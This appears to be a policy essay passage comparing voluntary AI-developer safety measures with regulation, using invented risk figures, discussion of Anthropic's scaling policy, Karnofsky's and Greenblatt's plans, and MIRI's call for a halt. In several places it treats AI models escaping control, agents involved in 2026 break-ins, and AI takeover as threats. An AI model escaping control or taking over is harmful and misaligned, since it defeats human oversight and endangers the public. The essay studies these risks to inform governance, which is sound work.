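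In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer found that people left the work to others least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule, as theory predicts. Under the weakest-link rule, a citizen who skimps on his dike floods his own land, whereas under the best-shot rule a laboratory can wait for another one to succeed. An AI developer has a reason to be careful like the citizen's, since it would suffer in its own disaster too. But a developer that skimps on safety may also win its rivals' customers, while a citizen with a low dike saves only the cost of building it.

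AI risk depends partly on the least careful developer and partly on the one that does best at safety. If any developer's model could escape and cause a disaster, the least careful developer matters most. If one developer finds a reliable way to keep models under control and publishes it, every developer can use it. The weakest-link rule, which counts only the least careful developer, is too simple, though, because the chances of disaster at several companies add up, even if one company accounts for most of the total.

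### Five developers with invented risks

Suppose four careful developers each have a 0.2% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and a fifth developer has a 2% chance. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. If the risks are independent, the chance that none of the five causes a catastrophe is 0.998⁴ × 0.98, or about 97.2%, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 2.8%.

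| What changes | Total risk in a year |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.8% |
| The four careful developers halve their own risk | 2.4% |
| The four careful developers remove their own risk entirely | 2.0% |
| A rule brings the fifth developer down to 0.5% | 1.3% |

Even if the four developers became perfectly safe, they couldn't reduce the total risk as much as the rule would, because together they account for only about 0.8 percentage points of it. They could do more by sharing what they know. If they discovered a technique that halved the risk at any company that used it, the total would fall to about 1.4% with the fifth developer using it too, but only to 2.4% without.

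The rule's advantage also depends on how careless the fifth developer is. If that developer had a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe and the rule still removed three-quarters of that risk, the rule would reduce total risk slightly less than the other four could by halving their own.

Now suppose the leading developer carries the 2% risk, because only its newest model is capable enough to escape control or design a dangerous successor. The four followers carry 0.2% each, so the total is again 2.8%. A law that applied only to released products might halve the followers' risk without changing what the leader does internally, lowering the total to 2.4%. If the leader chose to keep its newest model out of internal use until it had better safeguards, and this cut its risk to 0.5%, the total would be 1.3%. The voluntary decision would therefore reduce risk far more than the law, the reverse of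 the previous example.

The arithmetic is the same in both cases, but here a different company causes most of the risk and the law doesn't cover it. A law that covered internal deployment might also bring the leader down to 0.5%, and voluntary action would then lose this advantage.

It is hard to tell which case is closer to reality. The break-ins of 2026 involved agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which suggests that leading developers account for much of the risk. But a more secretive developer may have had similar incidents that nobody heard about.

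### When the danger comes before the law

Delay can also change which approach reduces risk more. In the original example, this could happen if the four careful developers halved their risk today but the rule for the fifth started after 18 months, as most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would.

| What happens | Total risk over two years | Total risk over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 5.5% | 13.2% |
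| The four halve their risk at once | 4.7% | 11.4% |
| The rule starts after 18 months | 4.8% | 8.4% |
| Both | 4.0% | 6.6% |

If the dangerous period lasts only two years, perhaps because much better safety methods then become available, the late rule and the immediate voluntary measure do about equally well. If it lasts five years, the rule does much better. The case for putting voluntary action first is therefore strongest for people who expect the worst danger to come very soon and pass quickly. People who expect it to come soon but last have reason to want both.

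An observer can test this condition by comparing the date a legal duty starts with the date developers or their evaluators first report the dangerous ability that the duty is meant to control. In late 2026 the condition holds for most measures stronger than the duties in force in California and the European Union. Illinois's first audits are due in 2028, and Congress has not passed any of the bills that would let officials block a model.

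### Decisions the rules don't reach

An observer can tell whether a rule covers a developer's decision by checking when the duty begins and whether an official may refuse permission at that point. A duty might begin when a company trains a model, uses it internally, or sells it.

The European duties begin when a model goes on the market. California's law covers internal use but doesn't let the state refuse permission for it. A developer could therefore skip Anthropic's 14-day wait and immediately use a new model to help build its successor without breaking any law.

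The condition therefore holds for most decisions about training and internal use. It would hold for far fewer if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act as drafted, because government evaluators would test models before internal deployment.

### Knowledge that only the developer has

A developer knows how its model behaved in training and which fixes worked. Officials who can't get that information may write a detailed rule that requires the wrong precautions. But even with that information, a developer can't always judge the danger.

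Holden Karnofsky wrote the Carnegie Endowment primer on if-then commitments, and later joined Anthropic and led the rewrite of its safety policy. He describes a "grey zone" in which a company can't show that the risk is low or persuade others that it is high. Anthropic strengthened its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. More than nine months later, he wrote that the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk from weapons was high, despite a well-funded randomised trial.

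A developer may also have a reason not to recognise a danger. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the rewritten policy by the research institute GovAI, the old version gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a higher threshold, because doing so would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. Karnofsky says he felt this pressure, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable judgements. A statute that attached the same consequences to a company's own findings would create the same incentive, which is a strong argument for having outsiders do the testing.

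If outside evaluators with good access to a company regularly find dangers that its staff missed, the developer is not the only one who can judge those dangers. In late 2026, officials and the public still largely cannot judge them independently, but evaluators working inside the companies, as METR does at Anthropic, are better able to.

### Legal duties that developers write themselves

California's law lets managers choose part of what it requires of their company. The European code of practice is partly similar. Its signatories agree to develop or release a model only if they judge its large-scale risks acceptable, and they write many of the criteria themselves. If a developer puts a firm limit in its framework, instead of writing that it "may" take a precaution, officials can enforce that limit.

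This condition clearly holds in late 2026. Observers can track its effect by comparing successive versions of a framework and marking every sentence that would oblige the company to stop, but they need to distinguish promises from advice. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, has separate sections for recommendations to the whole industry, the company's own safety roadmap and its risk reports. Karnofsky explains that when Anthropic introduced this structure in February, it stopped presenting its view of what would make AI safe worldwide as a plan for one company.

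Managers' drafting choices would matter less if the government set the thresholds. Until then, persuading a company to add one firm sentence to its framework may be the quickest way to create an enforceable limit, though the company could later remove the sentence.

### A lead that a developer can afford to spend

Anthropic argues in its rewritten policy, quoted by PC Gamer, that if one company paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor reported in February that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no single company could slow down unless regulators were involved.

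Another invented example shows what this argument requires. Suppose the leader has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe this year and could cut it to 0.5% by slowing down. If a rival overtook it, the leader's own risk would no longer matter much, but the rival would have a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe. Slowing down reduces the expected risk as long as the chance of the rival overtaking is below about 43%. If the rival would be no more dangerous than the leader is now, slowing down helps unless the rival is certain to overtake. So the possibility of being overtaken justifies not slowing down only if the rival would also be considerably more dangerous.

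*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) considers a scenario in which the leading company has two to nine months of lead time to spend on safety. If all progress stopped during a delay, a two-week delay would use up 5% to 23% of that lead, and a six-week delay 16% to 70%.

An observer can estimate a developer's lead by comparing when it and its rivals reach the same result on an independent test. Public models are an imperfect guide because a rival may have a better one that it hasn't released. Another way to judge is to see where a company stands after holding something back. Anthropic withheld Mythos for four months and was still among the leading developers afterwards. In late 2026, the condition seems to hold for delays of weeks and perhaps a few months. Nothing suggests that any company could stop for years and keep its lead.

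### Managers who are willing to slow down

The pauses of 2026 show that managers at OpenAI and Anthropic will sometimes accept a delay. A harder test is whether they keep to a delay after a rival releases a better model, or turn down a profitable launch when there has been no recent incident. Observers can also watch what happens to the people responsible for safety. A reader who replied to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #36* said that large organisations create teams and procedures easily but find them much harder to change. If so, a safety team with the power to delay a release may last longer than a company's promise to let it use that power.

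Employees can make managers more willing to slow down. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) says more than a thousand employees have called for a potential industry slowdown. But people who are willing to slow down with everyone else may not be willing to do it alone.

Karnofsky wrote in February that he didn't expect any frontier developer to pause or slow down significantly because of a policy like Anthropic's. The six-week delay that Anthropic announced in November doesn't clearly prove him wrong, since its written policy didn't require the delay and six weeks may not count as significant. In late 2026 the condition holds at two companies, for short delays. It can't hold for the careless fifth developer in the first example, because its managers see no reason to change and someone else has to persuade or compel them.

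### Asking companies for what they can manage

Karnofsky doesn't believe voluntary policies alone can make the risk very low, and he agrees that society can't leave the matter to the companies. He wants them to reduce the risk as much as they can for a given cost to the business.

He thinks a published policy works mainly because everyone in the company knows its leaders support the goal. Anthropic made its models harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons, which required help from many teams with other priorities. He believes the company would not have managed this without something like its policy. Its record on protecting model weights is more mixed. It put a lot of effort into a few measures, such as limiting how fast data could leave its systems, and he worries that it may have neglected more ordinary security.

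Protecting the weights from state-backed thieves was a much harder goal. Anthropic's leadership thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would become capable enough to need this protection within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or making security such a priority that the effect was similar. He expected a unilateral pause to make the company look alarmist and help its rivals raise money. He therefore prefers ambitious but achievable targets that regulators could later make compulsory.

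This approach makes sense if small improvements matter. Karnofsky's earlier essay, *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, argued that humanity has a nontrivial chance of avoiding an AI takeover even with very little additional effort. If the outcome is that uncertain, a modest safeguard could change it.

His critics reply that a company is cautious only if it acts cautiously, so there is less reason to want a careful developer in front if it speeds up to keep pace with a reckless one. They also point out that he has a financial interest, since he is married to Anthropic's president. That is a good reason to check his account of events inside the company against other evidence, but it doesn't refute his argument that an unachievable promise can distort a company's judgement of risk.

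### Planning for little time and little help

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research group Redwood Research, outlines what people could do about misalignment, the danger that AI systems pursue goals their makers didn't intend. His plans depend on how much political will there is, and across the first four, the time for safety work shrinks quickly as political will falls.

| Plan | Who makes it possible | Time or resources for safety work |
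|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
| B | The US government, by securing a lead | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading company, by using its own lead | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company | A limited share of computing power |

Under Plan C, the company would use its lead to make its AI systems trustworthy enough to take over much of the remaining work. Greenblatt expects this handoff to be quick and possibly "janky", meaning improvised and unreliable. Under Plan D, even the company's management gives little support, so the outcome may depend on what a few employees can do with the computing power they get.

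Developers' choices become more important further down this list, but they are also less likely to be enough. Plan A allows at least 13 times as long for safety work as Plan C. A company's decision may therefore be the main lever because better options have failed, which is not a reason to stop pursuing them.

The events of 2026 seem to fall between Plans C and D. Anthropic delayed training and moved engineers to safety work, which goes well beyond giving a small team some computing power. But no developer has promised to spend its whole lead on safety, as Plan C would probably require.

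### Why some people accept only a halt

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, argued in 2024 that voluntary frameworks are useful as one layer of defence but don't deserve most of the safety movement's political effort. It wanted binding legal requirements, including duties on companies that design chips or rent out computing power. It cited Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, former OpenAI board members who concluded that AI companies can't be trusted to govern themselves.

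Others think a national law would not be enough either. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors called in July for an international deal that included a verified slowdown by the United States and China. Companies in several countries would approach superintelligence slowly and disclose everything except their model weights, so that outsiders could check their work. The plan would still rely on developers to do the safety research, but they would face much less pressure to race.

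MIRI wants AI development to stop until people know how to do it safely. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) argues that if anyone, anywhere builds a superhuman AI with present methods, catastrophe is the most likely outcome. On this view, any one developer could cause the catastrophe, and even the most careful isn't careful enough. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) similarly finds the risk acceptable on only one of the paths it considers for governments, in which countries build the means to halt dangerous AI work and then use them. It rejects a light-touch approach like today's.

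Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, argues in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that shutting down one company or one country's data centre would not change the overall course of AI development. He wants a global treaty that restricts the specialised hardware used to train and run frontier systems. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) propose legal bans on dangerous research and several ways to verify that countries comply in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They believe their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but concede that the political will doesn't exist and that progress in AI could make the plan less effective.

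The disagreement between Karnofsky and MIRI depends heavily on how much a careful developer can reduce the danger. Suppose a careless company that built superintelligence would cause a catastrophe 50% of the time, and a careful one 5% of the time. Then it would matter enormously which company built it first and how its managers behaved. If the figures were 95% and 90%, the choice of company would matter little, and preventing anyone from building superintelligence would be far more valuable. These numbers are invented too, and no experiment on existing models can settle which pair is closer to the truth.

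Developers' choices can be useful even on MIRI's view, because companies and their staff can help create the political will for a treaty. Fortune (2026) reported in July that employees of rival AI companies had jointly asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for a slowdown. They didn't ask any company to slow down yet.
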